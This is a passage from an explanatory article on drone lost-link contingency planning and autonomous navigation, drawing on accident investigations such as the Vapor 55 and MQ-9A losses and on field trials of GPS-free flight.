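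This matters little to a pilot supervising a pre-programmed route over open fields, but it does matter to one flying by hand beside a crane. One remedy is to send the drone destinations instead of stick movements and let its software steer. This requires some flight autonomy even while the link is working.

### Satellites, mesh radios and relay drones

Better communications may be an alternative to autonomy. Satellite links do not need local masts, mesh radios pass messages from one device to the next, and a relay drone can hover where it has a line of sight to both the pilot and an aircraft behind a ridge. If some combination of these keeps the pilot connected, the drone does not need to decide anything itself. This alternative deserves serious consideration because much of the equipment is already on sale and some of it performs well in the air.

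The satellite evidence is the best of the three. Starlink's speed and delivery rate on the American flights were good enough for supervising a drone. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (Figaro, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same kind of terminal on a large eight-rotor drone in a part of Sicily without cellular coverage. The satellite connection was meant to give someone on the ground internet access, but it could also carry commands. Delay was usually below 50 milliseconds, with spikes of up to 140 milliseconds about every 13 seconds, which the researchers attribute mainly to switches between satellites or beams. A few packets were lost. The wifi from the drone to the user failed beyond about 200 metres, which limits the internet service on the ground but does not affect the pilot's use of the satellite connection.

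The two studies disagree about manoeuvring. Figaro and colleagues saw occasional dropouts when the drone made fast, complex movements. Chintareddy and colleagues found almost no relation between a fixed-wing drone's banking and its connection. In an earlier ground test, however, they tilted the terminal by 60 degrees, and in one direction the delay rose above 800 milliseconds and almost no data got through. A likely explanation is that only steep tilts disrupt the connection. If so, a multicopter that tilts steeply to resist a gust or avoid an obstacle could lose its satellite link just when the pilot wants to intervene.

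Weight is a bigger obstacle for small teams. The terminal weighs 1.16 kg, more than a DJI Mavic Pro, and draws 25 to 40 watts. It shortened the Sicilian drone's flight time by only about 8%, but that aircraft can lift 10 kg. The tests also took place under clear skies with an open view.

That view is essential. The terminal's field of view is a cone of sky 110 degrees wide, so anything that rises more than 35 degrees above the horizon blocks part of it. For a drone flying near the ground, a 20-metre line of trees does this when it is within about 29 metres. The link may come and go under a dense canopy or in a narrow street, and there is no link deep inside a building.

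Congestion is less of a problem for commands than for imagery, because commands and status messages are tiny. Hotspots used in the Hurricane Ian response failed to carry thousands of photographs. In the American tests, about 65% of upload measurements were below 5 megabits per second on both cellular and Starlink, which is very slow for uploading a day's imagery but ample for telling a drone to turn round. On a crowded network, a drone team can protect the command link by giving it priority or by sending less video.

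Mesh radios suit places where people and vehicles are spread out. Sheh and colleagues describe networks that automatically reroute messages as drones, trucks and responders move in and out of range. They say the technology works in demonstrations, but stress that this is not the same as integrating it reliably into public safety work. Every team also needs compatible equipment. A path becomes less reliable as it adds hops. If each of two hops works 99% of the time and the message needs both, the path works about 98% of the time. A mesh does better only where it has a second route.

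Relay drones can solve the ridge problem, though they have been used mostly to restore phone service. Choi and Li list deployments of "Flying COWs", airborne cell sites, after the Maui fires, at a Texas hospital after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, and in eight cities after Hurricane Helene. A relay for phone service also needs a connection to the outside network, and in Choi and Li's model, a weak connection limits what extra drones can achieve. A relay that only links a pilot to another drone doesn't need that connection.

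A relay's power limits are harder to avoid. If a relay flies for 40 minutes and takes 80 minutes to recharge, keeping one in the air takes three aircraft, plus a generator and somebody to launch them. A cable from the ground can supply power continuously, but it fixes the relay in one place. Ihsan, Asif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive UAV Communications for URLLC*, a design article without field trials, that a relay in mountains has to keep moving to maintain line of sight, which drains its battery. They want software on the relay to choose those movements, so the relay would need more autonomy even as it reduced the other drone's need for it.

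### The losses that remain

For ordinary outdoor flights, the engineer is mostly right. If a link is down 1% to 2% of the time and its backup also fails during a tenth of those outages, the drone is out of contact for roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of its flight time, or one to two hours in every 1,000. Adding more links that fail for the same reasons barely reduces this. The figure is an estimate because the tenth is an assumption, but affordable links are unlikely to bring it to zero, since radios break, jammers can block signals, and all the antennas are on the same airframe.

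An hour or two is long enough that every drone still needs a contingency plan, but it is a weak reason to buy software that can finish the task alone. If a survey drone flies home once in several hundred flights and goes out again that afternoon, its owner has lost very little.

A drone sent into a collapsed car park or under thick forest may be out of contact for most of its flight, and operators can predict this loss before take-off. They can either extend the link, using relays at the doorway or an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone, or send an aircraft that can operate without it. A fibre is immune to jamming but can snag on rubble. In an unstable building, somebody may have to risk their life to put a relay in place.

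## Choosing what the drone does when the link drops

Even two good links will sometimes fail at the same time, so the operator has to decide before take-off what the drone will do if they do. The contingency plan must set how long the signal has to be missing before the link counts as lost, whether the drone should then wait, where it should go, and how the pilot retakes control if the link returns. Investigators have found mistakes at each of these steps, and in several cases the aircraft correctly followed settings that were wrong.

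### How long a silence counts as a lost link

The Vapor 55, a 25 kg uncrewed helicopter, heads for home after losing its data link for 10 seconds in automatic flight, or for 2 seconds when the pilot is flying by hand. These settings appear in ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), an Australian accident investigation.

A shorter timer makes sense in manual flight because the aircraft has no route to follow. If the autopilot holds the last stick position while it waits, as PX4 does, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres in 2 seconds and 150 metres in 10. In automatic flight, the drone stays on a path that somebody has checked, so waiting a few more seconds adds little risk.

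A timer as short as 2 seconds would not be triggered by the worst cellular handover in the American test flights. Longer gaps, such as those behind a building, should appear in the operator's own link logs. A reasonable setting is slightly longer than the ordinary gaps in those logs, provided the drone can't reach an obstacle in that time.

The timer also has to respond to the right signal. On 14 February 2025, the control unit for a Tekever AR5, a twin-engined uncrewed aeroplane, lost power while the aircraft was flying from Lydd in south-east England. The aircraft had software for returning home, but it circled instead. According to *Tekever AR5 Evolution MK 2.3, G-TEKG* (2025), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), it was still receiving a "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows the link is alive, and was set to circle in that situation.

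The crew's backup power supply had probably tripped when someone unplugged a laptop. Connecting a generator to the same backup unit didn't help, so the crew borrowed another unit from a neighbouring control station. Unlabelled plugs slowed them down. After 18 minutes they had enough control to land the aircraft normally. On this account, which relies on the pilot's report and the operator's own investigation, the fault lay in the ground equipment and in the plan's definition of a lost link. The AAIB mentions no time limit on the circling, which would have continued until the heartbeat stopped or the crew reconnected.

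A similar half-working connection contributed to the crash of an American RQ-4B, a large surveillance drone, in August 2021. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, a workstation locked up and the aircraft had to fly a stored route back to base. The pilot didn't cut the ground connection in time, so the drone didn't descend as planned and crashed in a field.

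A better test of the link is whether the aircraft has recently received a valid message from a control station that can steer it. The crew also needs a quick way to stop transmissions from the ground, so they can trigger the contingency plan themselves.

### Whether to wait for the link

Once the timer has run out, the drone can hover or circle while it waits for the link to return, or it can move to where reconnecting is more likely. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes an existing design that moves the aircraft, either by climbing or by flying back to the last waypoint where the link worked.

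Climbing helps if a hill or building is blocking the radio, but it may take the drone into the path of other aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a manoeuvre the drone's operator can predict may still surprise other pilots, who don't know that the drone has lost its link. Going back is safer than climbing when there is something overhead. Neither manoeuvre helps if the fault is on the ground, as it was at Lydd.

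Waiting also uses energy that the drone may need later, so a three-minute wait can be safe at the start of a flight and dangerous near the end. The wait should end when the time runs out or when the battery drops to the level needed for the next action, whichever comes first.

### Where the drone should go

The operator has six main options, and can combine them in sequence.

| Action | Safest when | How it fails |
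|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The gap is likely to be short and the battery is well charged | Uses up the energy for getting home |
| Return home | The way back is clear and somebody has checked the home point | Wrong home point, obstacles, headwind |
| Land in place | The ground below is flat and empty | Water, traffic, trees or people below |
| Divert to a prepared site | Home is too far away or lies upwind | Somebody or something is occupying the site |
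| Continue the mission | The route is fixed, the ground and airspace are empty, and turning back is no safer | Nobody can respond to a change on the route |
| Flight termination | The drone is about to leave its permitted area and the ground below is empty | It hits whatever is below, or the device doesn't work |

Return-to-home is a sensible default for a small drone near its pilot, because the crew usually already controls access to the take-off point. This reason weakens as the drone travels further. On a long route, a prepared landing site may be closer than the take-off point, and landing in place may be better than a long flight over houses.

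Flight termination works best over water or empty land. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes a Fire Scout helicopter that couldn't lock on to the landing system of its ship, USS Simpson. The operators still had control, so after several approaches they could move it a safe distance away before ditching it.

Automatic termination leaves less choice. The AAIB reports that in March 2025, one of 540 drones in a light show in Durham climbed to 196 metres and left its geofence. Its motors cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the empty safety area, which extended 60 metres from the display. Without air resistance, a fall from that height would take about 6.3 seconds, long enough for a drone moving sideways at 8 metres per second to travel 50 metres. A safety area wide enough for the planned height may therefore be too small for a drone that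 has climbed above that height.

Termination can also fail. According to the official report on a British demonstration flight, quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, the kill switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights to Gatwick wait to land, and crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out. A termination device is more reliable if it works independently of the systems it is meant to stop.

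### Returning against the wind

Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 12 metres per second loses its link 3 km from home. In still air, it needs 3,000 ÷ 12 = 250 seconds to get back, or a little over 4 minutes. A headwind of 7 metres per second cuts its ground speed to 12 − 7 = 5 metres per second, so the return takes 600 seconds, or 10 minutes.

If the plan keeps a fixed reserve of 25% of a 30-minute battery, the drone flies for 7.5 minutes, covers 2.25 km and comes down 750 metres short of home. The pilot gets little warning on the flight out, because the same wind pushed the drone to its 3 km point in about 2 minutes 40 seconds.

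| Headwind on the way home | Speed over the ground | Time to fly 3 km | Distance covered in 7.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m/s | 4.2 minutes | 5.4 km |
| 3 m/s | 9 m/s | 5.6 minutes | 4.1 km |
| 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 7.1 minutes | 3.2 km |
| 7 m/s | 5 m/s | 10 minutes | 2.3 km |
| 9 m/s | 3 m/s | 16.7 minutes | 1.4 km |

The fixed reserve is not enough once the headwind exceeds about 5.3 metres per second. Above that speed, even a small increase in headwind makes the return much longer. An increase from 7 to 9 metres per second adds almost 7 minutes. A crosswind slows the drone less than a headwind of the same speed. With a 7 metre-per-second wind blowing straight across the route, the drone's ground speed is about 9.7 metres per second, and it gets home in just over 5 minutes.

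To return safely, the drone needs:

remaining flight time ≥ distance home ÷ (airspeed − headwind) + waiting time + landing time + margin

The *point of no return* is where the battery time left equals the time the contingency plan needs. If the plan allows one minute for waiting, one for landing and two for margin, a drone 3 km out in the 7 metre-per-second wind must start the plan with at least 14 minutes of battery left, which is nearly half the total.

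Almost every quantity in this rule changes during the flight. The distance changes as the drone moves. The wind varies with time and height, and it may be stronger at the return height than where the drone was working. Remaining flight time doesn't fall steadily, because climbing uses extra power. *A Survey of Medical Drones* (Chhetri, Jetawatthana and Khamvilai, 2025) adds that cold reduces the usable capacity of lithium-polymer batteries. A point of no return calculated before take-off can therefore be wrong ten minutes later, so it must be recalculated in flight. The pilot can do this from the aircraft's data while the link works, but only the drone can do it after the link drops.

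This takes some flight autonomy, but not much. The software must estimate the headwind and repeat a short calculation every few seconds.

The same calculation can change the destination. At 19 metres per second, the drone reaches a prepared site 5 km downwind in 4.4 minutes, less than half the time it needs to fly 3 km home. Software that picks the nearest site by distance would wrongly send it home.

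For a delivery aircraft, the wind can also make it quicker to carry on. If a route of length D has a tailwind on the way out, the times to home and to the destination are equal when the aircraft has travelled:

D × (airspeed − wind) ÷ (2 × airspeed)

On a 10 km route in the same wind, that point is only about 2.1 km from the start. Beyond it, the aircraft can reach its destination sooner than it can get home. This is a good reason to continue the mission without a link, as long as someone at the destination can keep the landing area clear.

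### A search drone, an indoor drone and a delivery aircraft

A search drone flown by hand usually has no useful route to continue when the link drops. The obvious plan is for it to hover briefly and then return, because the crew is nearby and wants it back. Landing in place is worse over woods, water or a quarry, where people often go missing.

Crews shouldn't assume that the return function will work as they expect. DroneDJ reports that a pilot on a British police search lost sight of his drone's orientation in mist and pressed return-to-home. The drone was about 120 metres from its take-off point and didn't fly back as he expected. In December 2025, another drone searching for a missing person in County Durham began an automatic return because its battery was low. The AAIB (2026) records that the pilot's side cancelled the return and flew the drone manually, and that the drone later had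 a collision. The entry relies on the operator's account and can't establish whether the automatic return would have avoided the collision. Neither case began with a lost link, but both involved the function a crew would depend on after losing one.

Indoors, a drone that climbs before returning home may hit the ceiling, and a straight path home may run through several walls. Satellite positioning may also be poor or absent. If the drone can track its position without satellites, it is better for it to hover briefly and then retrace its path to the last place where it had a link. If it can't, landing may be the best choice. The drop is short, but the drone could land on a trapped person, and the crew may never recover it. Losing the drone may be acceptable when searching an unstable building.

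For a delivery aircraft, the choice depends heavily on what lies under the route. Nagarajan and colleagues compare three examples. In a proposed delivery service to an offshore wind farm, a drone in an emergency returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to protect people and turbines. A cargo flight between small airports can divert to another airport. An aircraft carrying relief supplies after a disaster may have neither an alternate airport nor a known patch of empty ground, and the relief agency may need it for the next flight.

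The case for smarter software is therefore strongest for the disaster flight. But an operator can also improve the drone's options by sending someone to inspect two or three landing sites along the route, if the roads are passable.

### Wrong home points and return heights

The Vapor 55 was on a test flight at a beach near Ballina, New South Wales, on 27 September 2016. The pilot flew it by hand for about seven minutes before the data link failed. The drone then switched to its home mode and set off for a point in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 km to the north, and nobody found it.

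The ATSB traced the error to the map. The pilot had loaded an image into the control software and entered the coordinates of two points to position it. The software defaulted to the northern hemisphere, and one point kept a northern latitude. Because the pilot placed the home point and waypoints by dragging icons across the image, all of them were wrong. The pilot and an observer reported checking each waypoint before take-off. A separate page of the software showed the planned distance, which could have exposed the mistake, but the operator's checklist didn't include checking that page.

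The cause of the link failure remains unknown. It matters less than the plan, because the helicopter would have gone the same way if the pilot had pressed the home button with a perfect link. The report is inconsistent about the delay. In the flight narrative, the helicopter switched to home mode 30 seconds after the signal was lost, but the later analysis gives the 2-second setting.

A simple software check would have caught this. The helicopter could fly for at most an hour, so it would have needed to travel at 1,200 km/h to reach its home point. Software can block takeoff when the home point is out of range, which requires no autonomy in the air.

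A correct plan doesn't help if it never reaches the aircraft. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-9A, T/N 12-4175* describes an example from May 2017 that cost $10.3 million. One crew flew the MQ-9A, a large military drone, by satellite during its mission, then handed it to a second crew for landing. Each crew had its own stored route for the aircraft to follow if it stopped receiving commands.

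The landing crew tried to send the aircraft its route. A recording shows that the control station briefly displayed a message that it was transmitting, but the aircraft never received the route. The crew had two later chances to resend it, and there is no evidence that they did.

As the aircraft approached the airfield, a high-power signal from another MQ-9A on the ground drowned out its downlink. The landing crew could still send commands but couldn't see what the aircraft was doing. They followed the emergency procedure and switched off the uplink so that the aircraft would fly its stored route. But the stored route was an old one, which led away from the airfield and back towards the mission area. It also included a command to turn off the transmitters the landing crew needed to find the aircraft.

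The satellite link might have saved the aircraft, but the landing crew had already turned off the modem, which was common practice because it freed the first crew for other work. The aircraft ran out of fuel 2 hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. The US Air Force blamed both the interference and the failure to send the new route. The lesson for a civil operator is to have the drone send its stored plan back to the ground, and to check that copy instead of the one on the controller.

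Return height causes a more ordinary kind of accident. If a drone takes off in a valley with a return height of 50 metres, and the way home crosses a 40-metre rise with 20-metre trees on it, it will hit the trees. Setting the height above the tallest obstacle on the route prevents this, but the climb can also be dangerous. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025), from the British safety-reporting programme CHIRP, includes an apparent return-to-home that climbed into overhead power lines. In the Surrey case CHIRP discusses, the initial account was that a mapping drone had behaved erratically and ignored a return command, but its flight log suggested that it hit something after the pilot pressed the return button, probably a cable between two pylons. A crew working under wires should choose landing or hovering, or move the drone sideways into the open before it climbs.

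### When the aircraft doesn't follow its plan

The US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River, Maryland, on 2 August 2010. The helicopter was supposed to return to base but instead flew north-west into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy said a "software anomaly" had allowed the aircraft to depart from its programmed procedures (FlightGlobal, 2010). The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about half an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*.

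The Navy restricted flights and wrote a software correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a user's action also contributed. On these accounts, the lost link exposed the danger, but the main fault was in the software that should have handled it. The second ground station ended the flyaway, which is a good reason for an operator to keep a spare ready.

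An Army RQ-7B Shadow travelled much further after losing its connection soon after a catapult launch from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017. *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*, in Stars and Stripes, reports that soldiers searched nearby and concluded that the drone had probably broken up. Its radio link had a range of 77 miles, but nine days after the launch a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, about 630 miles along its track.

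The Army was still investigating when the article appeared, and the public account doesn't establish whether the return plan was missing, wrong or not followed by the software. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on uncrewed systems, suggested that the aircraft kept flying on its last heading. That doesn't fit well with the radar track, which shows it flying east and then turning sharply north after it crossed into New Mexico. Wind could have bent the path, but probably not by 90 degrees. The link clearly failed, but that alone doesn't explain why the aircraft flew for five hours.

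The search also went wrong, because the Army assumed an aircraft it couldn't contact must have crashed close by. A tracker with its own power and transmitter would have helped. After losing its Vapor 55, the Australian operator said it would look into fitting satellite-positioning or cellular trackers, though a cellular tracker needs coverage wherever the drone ends up.

### A lost link with another fault

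A lost link can be a symptom of a more serious fault. After an MQ-1B Predator disappeared from its crew's screens in August 2017, the manufacturer concluded that a failed control module inside the aircraft most likely caused the crash, according to Air Combat Command. A second radio or a contingency plan would do little good if the computer that has to carry out their instructions is broken.

In September 2015, another MQ-1B briefly lost its satellite link just as it entered cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost in the Clouds* reports that the operator then tried to turn back, but ice and turbulence had degraded the aircraft's performance and it stalled. Although the link returned quickly, the weather had by then become the more urgent problem.

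For a drone returning home after losing its link, the most awkward second failure is the loss of satellite navigation. A DJI Matrice 200 was returning near a gold mine's airfield in Western Australia when its GPS malfunctioned. It stopped responding to the controls, disappeared from view and was never recovered, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 200, Monday 16 September 2019*. False position estimates can also trigger the wrong response. The light-show drone in Durham probably left its geofence because vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its estimates of position and height.

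The plan should rank the drone's responses. If the battery runs low while the drone is waiting for the link to return, it should stop waiting. If its position estimate is bad, it should not try to fly home by satellite navigation, and if a motor is failing, it should land on the nearest acceptable ground. Testing each response separately won't show what happens when two of them conflict.

### When the link comes back

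Pilots may be tempted to resume a flight too soon after the link is restored. AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) describes a helicopter drone on a test flight in South Wales in March 2025, its first since the operator had fitted a powerful new transponder. The control unit reported three radio failures that cleared by themselves. After the last one, the aircraft diverted to a prepared "rally point" and began a landing sequence, as planned. The pilot acknowledged this and switched back to automatic flight to finish the remaining waypoints.

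Soon afterwards, 10 of the 12 control channels carried values outside the range that the control unit could send. The motor-power signal fell to a value that cut the power, and the aircraft dropped to the ground and burned. In later tests, the manufacturer disconnected the radio and found that the system held its last values, so a loss of signal alone didn't explain the crash. The AAIB concluded that interference had corrupted the commands, and that the transponder was the likely but unconfirmed source.

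The link failed, but the lost-link plan could have limited the damage. Three radio failures in a few minutes are a good reason to let a landing continue. Autopilots can also reject commands with impossible values and treat them as a lost link, but setting the limits takes care because normal readings can fall outside the listed range, as this aircraft's motor-power reading slightly did.

A pilot with a working link can still misunderstand the aircraft's condition. Air Combat Command attributes the March 2016 crash of an MQ-1B to a lost data link and the crew's mistaken view of the aircraft's control settings. The crew had regained control before the crash. In a March 2025 accident near Coventry, an Orca delivery drone took off while a safety pilot's controller was still in its "disarm" position. Britain's AAIB found that the mismatch between controller and aircraft, combined with a software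 bug, led to a shutdown in flight.

After reconnecting, the drone should continue its contingency action until the pilot deliberately takes over. The pilot should first check the flight mode, position, battery and switch settings. The Vapor 55 partly follows this approach because in home mode it ignores the joystick until the pilot selects manual control on the computer. That prevents an accidental takeover, but it can confuse a pilot who moves the stick and gets no response. The Ballina pilot reported trying a "hold" command without success, but the control station's data contains no record of it. If the link was still down, no command would have reached the helicopter anyway.

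### Software that chooses between plans

Most of the responses above are fixed rules with one trigger each. Nagarajan and colleagues want drones to generate several plans, score them, and carry out the best one. If two plans would complete the same deliveries, for example, the software would choose the one that kept an extra landing site within reach. It could also drop one delivery to protect the rest.

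The survey finds plenty of work on parts of this problem, including routing around bad weather and choosing emergency landing sites, but little that combines them. The main gap it identifies is how to choose which goals to give up. The proposed system is still a design, which the researchers intend to build and test in flight.

They also accept that ordinary automation may be enough for most cargo flights. An operator can get much of the benefit from simpler software that calculates which prepared sites the drone can reach and picks the highest-ranked one. This would handle the headwind example without giving the drone any authority over its mission. The case for such authority is strongest on relief flights with several destinations, where a blocked landing site might otherwise send the drone home with supplies that another village needs.

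Nagarajan and colleagues argue that losing the operator's link shouldn't be critical for a highly autonomous drone, but that the drone would still need a continuous connection to outside services for information such as weather and airspace closures, unless its own sensors could supply that information. A storm that cuts the operator's link may well cut off those services too.

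## Flying and searching without outside help

A drone that has lost its command link, satellite navigation and outside services still has its sensors, its computer and whatever the crew loaded before take-off. To carry on, it has to estimate its own movement, map its surroundings, plan a path, choose where to look next and keep enough energy to get back. If it is searching for people, it also has to recognise them and alert somebody who can help.

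### Estimating movement and correcting drift

A drone's inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get distance, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position 18 metres out after one minute.

A camera keeps this error down. The software picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a window, and works out the drone's movement from how those points shift between frames. Engineers call this combination of camera and inertial sensor *visual-inertial odometry*. With a single camera, a short movement close to a wall can shift the points as much as a long movement further away, so the software gets the scale of the movement from the inertial sensor or from a laser that measures distance.

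Some error still builds up as the drone flies, which engineers call drift. If drift is 1% of the distance flown, after 2 km the drone is 20 metres from where its software places it, which could send rescuers to the wrong house. Heading errors can be worse, since an error of one degree puts the drone about 35 metres to one side over the same distance. A compass limits heading errors, but steel and reinforced concrete disturb its readings.

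A drone can remove much of the error in its position estimate by recognising a place it has already mapped. Suppose it flies a 2 km circuit and returns to a doorway that it mapped at the start. If its position estimate is now 20 metres off, the doorway appears 20 metres from its place on the map. Once the software matches the two views, it can correct the current position and spread the correction back along the route, moving a point halfway round by about 10 metres. This also improves the mapped position of any victim the drone found there.

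This can go wrong if the building has two identical doorways and the software matches the wrong one. It also doesn't help a drone on a one-way flight through places it has never seen.

### Mapping, exploring and turning back

A lidar or depth camera measures the distance to surfaces in many directions. Mapping software divides the space around the drone into small cubes and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. It marks the cubes a laser beam crosses as free and the cube where the beam stops as occupied. The planner then looks for a route through the free cubes.

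*UAVs Beneath the Surface* (Petrlík, Petráček and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone that flies and searches underground without outside help. Its planner accepts any gap the drone can fit through, then shifts the path away from the walls wherever there is more room. It makes a new plan every two seconds and checks five times a second whether the drone is about to hit something. If so, the drone stops or plans again, depending on how much time is left before the collision.

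To explore, the software looks for borders between free and unknown space. It scores each possible viewpoint by estimating how many of the drone's sensor beams would reach unknown space, then subtracts a penalty for flying to that viewpoint. If one viewpoint scores 60 with a penalty of 45, and another scores 30 with a penalty of 10, the drone goes to the second.

This rule can leave half-searched rooms all over a building. Petrlík and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that gives higher scores to viewpoints further from the entrance. The drone will then usually fly to a dead end first and inspect the walls on its way back. It also has to remember the side passages it skipped. *OmniPlanner* (2026), which reports an aerial robot's exploration of an abandoned mine, warns that a planner that considers only the robot's immediate surroundings can stop at the end of one corridor with other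 branches unexplored.

Choosing the next corridor is a narrow form of mission autonomy, because the crew still chooses the building and people set the scoring rule. In the Czech system, after the drone enters, the software closes off the entrance on the map so that the drone won't explore back towards the rescuers.

The drone uses its highest estimate of the return time to calculate its point of no return, and turns for home when it reaches that point. Underground, the estimate must be based on the route through the tunnel, because a straight line home may pass through rock. The drone needs a larger margin in heat and bad weather. Chhetri and colleagues note that rotors must spin faster in hot, thin air, and that rain and snow increase drag and make propellers less efficient.

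The route home may also become blocked. If the Czech software finds no path back, it sends the drone through places it has already visited until it reaches the blockage. The drone continues if the blockage clears.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge from 2017 to 2021 to improve robots that search tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. For the final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, it hid 40 objects along an 880-metre course. Each team had an hour to search with its robots. One person could command them whenever a signal got through, but nobody could go in after them. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres.

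Petrlík and colleagues entered three drones alongside their ground robots. The first flew 69 metres before colliding with one of the team's ground robots. The team had omitted collision avoidance between robots because it could have left them stuck facing each other in a narrow corridor.

The second drone flew 119 metres and hit a thin metal rod sticking out of a wall. Some laser beams had hit the rod and marked its cubes as occupied. Other beams passed through the same cubes and hit the wall behind, which changed the cubes back to free. The planner then sent the drone through them.

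The third flew 304 metres. In a corridor with few features, its position estimate drifted and corrupted the map until every place it could explore next seemed blocked. It hovered until the battery ran out. To save computing power, the team had left overall map correction out of the onboard software, which may have made the drift harder to fix.

None of the three got back to the start, but they still found objects. The researchers consider the system useful to rescuers, which is fair for scouting places too dangerous for people, but a rescue team using it should plan for losing aircraft.

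The same team finished second in the simulated competition, with 215 points to the winner's 223. One of its simulated drones flew 3,560 metres in a single run, almost 12 times as far as the best real drone. The simulated courses were much larger, which explains part of the difference. The simulation also left out propeller vibration, which disturbs real inertial sensors, and allowed almost unlimited computing power.

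### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Drones have since flown much further outdoors without satellite navigation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a German competition at an airbase in Bavaria. The organisers set a 9 km course through buildings, forest and open fields. They banned satellite navigation, reconnaissance flights and flying above 25 metres. Teams got the waypoints on a paper map half an hour before the start.

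On a one-way course like this, the drone can't correct its drift by returning to a place it has already seen. Werner and colleagues corrected the drift with public height data. The drone's lidar measured the buildings and trees around it, and the software compared their edges with those in the stored height data. It tracked many possible positions, moved them all as the drone flew, and favoured those where the edges matched. All the computing ran on the drone.

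| Area | Distance | Average error, odometry and compass | Average error, with height matching | Why the flight ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m | Test finished |
| Buildings | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m | Software fault |
| Buildings and fields | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m | Low battery |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m | Hardware fault |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m | Low battery |
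| Buildings and fields | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m | Low battery |

(The averages are root mean square errors, which give large errors extra weight.)

Height matching helped most where the drift was worst. In two flights it made the position estimate slightly less accurate, but the researchers had to reconstruct the true path by hand, with an uncertainty of up to 5 metres, so a difference of 1 or 2 metres means little. Without height matching, the error exceeded 1% of the distance in four of the six flights, so my 20-metre example is optimistic for these flights.

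According to the paper's results, the flights over 1 km ended because of one low battery, one software fault and one hardware fault, although the paper elsewhere attributes the endings to batteries. The faults matter because a drone out of contact has no pilot to take over. The longest flight averaged only 1.4 metres per second, and at that speed the full course would have taken about 1 hour 47 minutes to fly. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously.

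In *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight*, Stone, Petersen and Peterson (2026) flew a quadcopter at 30 metres per second without GPS, using a thermal camera, an inertial sensor, a laser rangefinder, a barometer and a compass. They report that its position estimate drifted by less than 2% over kilometre-scale flights, or less than 40 metres after 2 km. At that speed, air pressure around the drone made the barometer's height reading wrong by more than 15 metres, so the team had to train software to correct it.

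Indoor and underground flights have been slower. *A Self-Rotating Tri-Rotor UAV for Field of View Expansion and Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports a 63-metre flight through an underground car park in 125 seconds, without external positioning or a stored map. The researchers supplied a few waypoints, and the drone planned the path between them. In *UniPilot* (2025), a drone explored part of a Norwegian mine and returned to its starting point. The same equipment guided inspections of a ship's cargo tank in complete darkness and of an industrial process tank.

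These are good demonstrations of flight autonomy, and the mine flight includes some mission autonomy. They don't show how often such a drone would come back from a collapsed building. To measure that, researchers would need to make many flights in different buildings and count every loss.

### Low-cost drones with the computer on the ground

Onboard computers and extra sensors add weight and cost, and the aircraft has to be large enough to carry them. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs* (Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke, 2025) describes a system that avoids this by using unmodified consumer drones such as the DJI Mini 3 Pro. Each drone sends video to its hand-held controller, where an Android app estimates the drone's movement and steers it around obstacles. A separate ground computer combines the images from several drones into one 3D map, and a single operator can supervise all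 the drones.

The researchers flew three drones at once in a rescue-robotics test hall. In a separate test, one drone reached all five target positions in each of five runs and stayed within 4.7 cm of the target on average. That figure comes from the drone's own position estimate, so it measures how well the app steers but not whether the estimate drifted. Another drone flew through a laboratory door after the operator started a special mode. The app normally keeps a safety distance too large for the doorway, because the obstacle sensors can't measure reliably below half a metre.

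In an outdoor test, points in the system's 3D map were 8 cm from a lidar survey on average, though this calculation limited the effect of points more than half a metre away.

This could be very useful for a fire service with a few cheap drones and a crew at the entrance. But the app runs on the ground and sends its steering commands over the radio link. If the link fails, the drone loses contact with the operator as well as the app's navigation and obstacle avoidance, leaving only its built-in functions. Schleich and colleagues don't test how the drone behaves after the link fails.

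Even with the link working, the drone moved about half a second after the operator's command, and the movement appeared on the operator's screen 839 milliseconds after the command. The wireless connection between the ground computer and the controller accounted for only 4.5 milliseconds of this delay. The operator therefore moves a virtual target in the 3D map and lets the app steer the drone. The team plans to test the system with first responders.

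A buyer should ask where the navigation software runs, because a drone that "works without GPS" may still depend on its controller to find the way out of a basement.

### Dust, darkness, smoke, wires and water

Each sensor has conditions in which it works badly, and the usual remedies have limits of their own.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Possible remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
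| Dust or fog | Laser reflections from particles look like obstacles | Filter out weak reflections | The filter may remove real obstacles |
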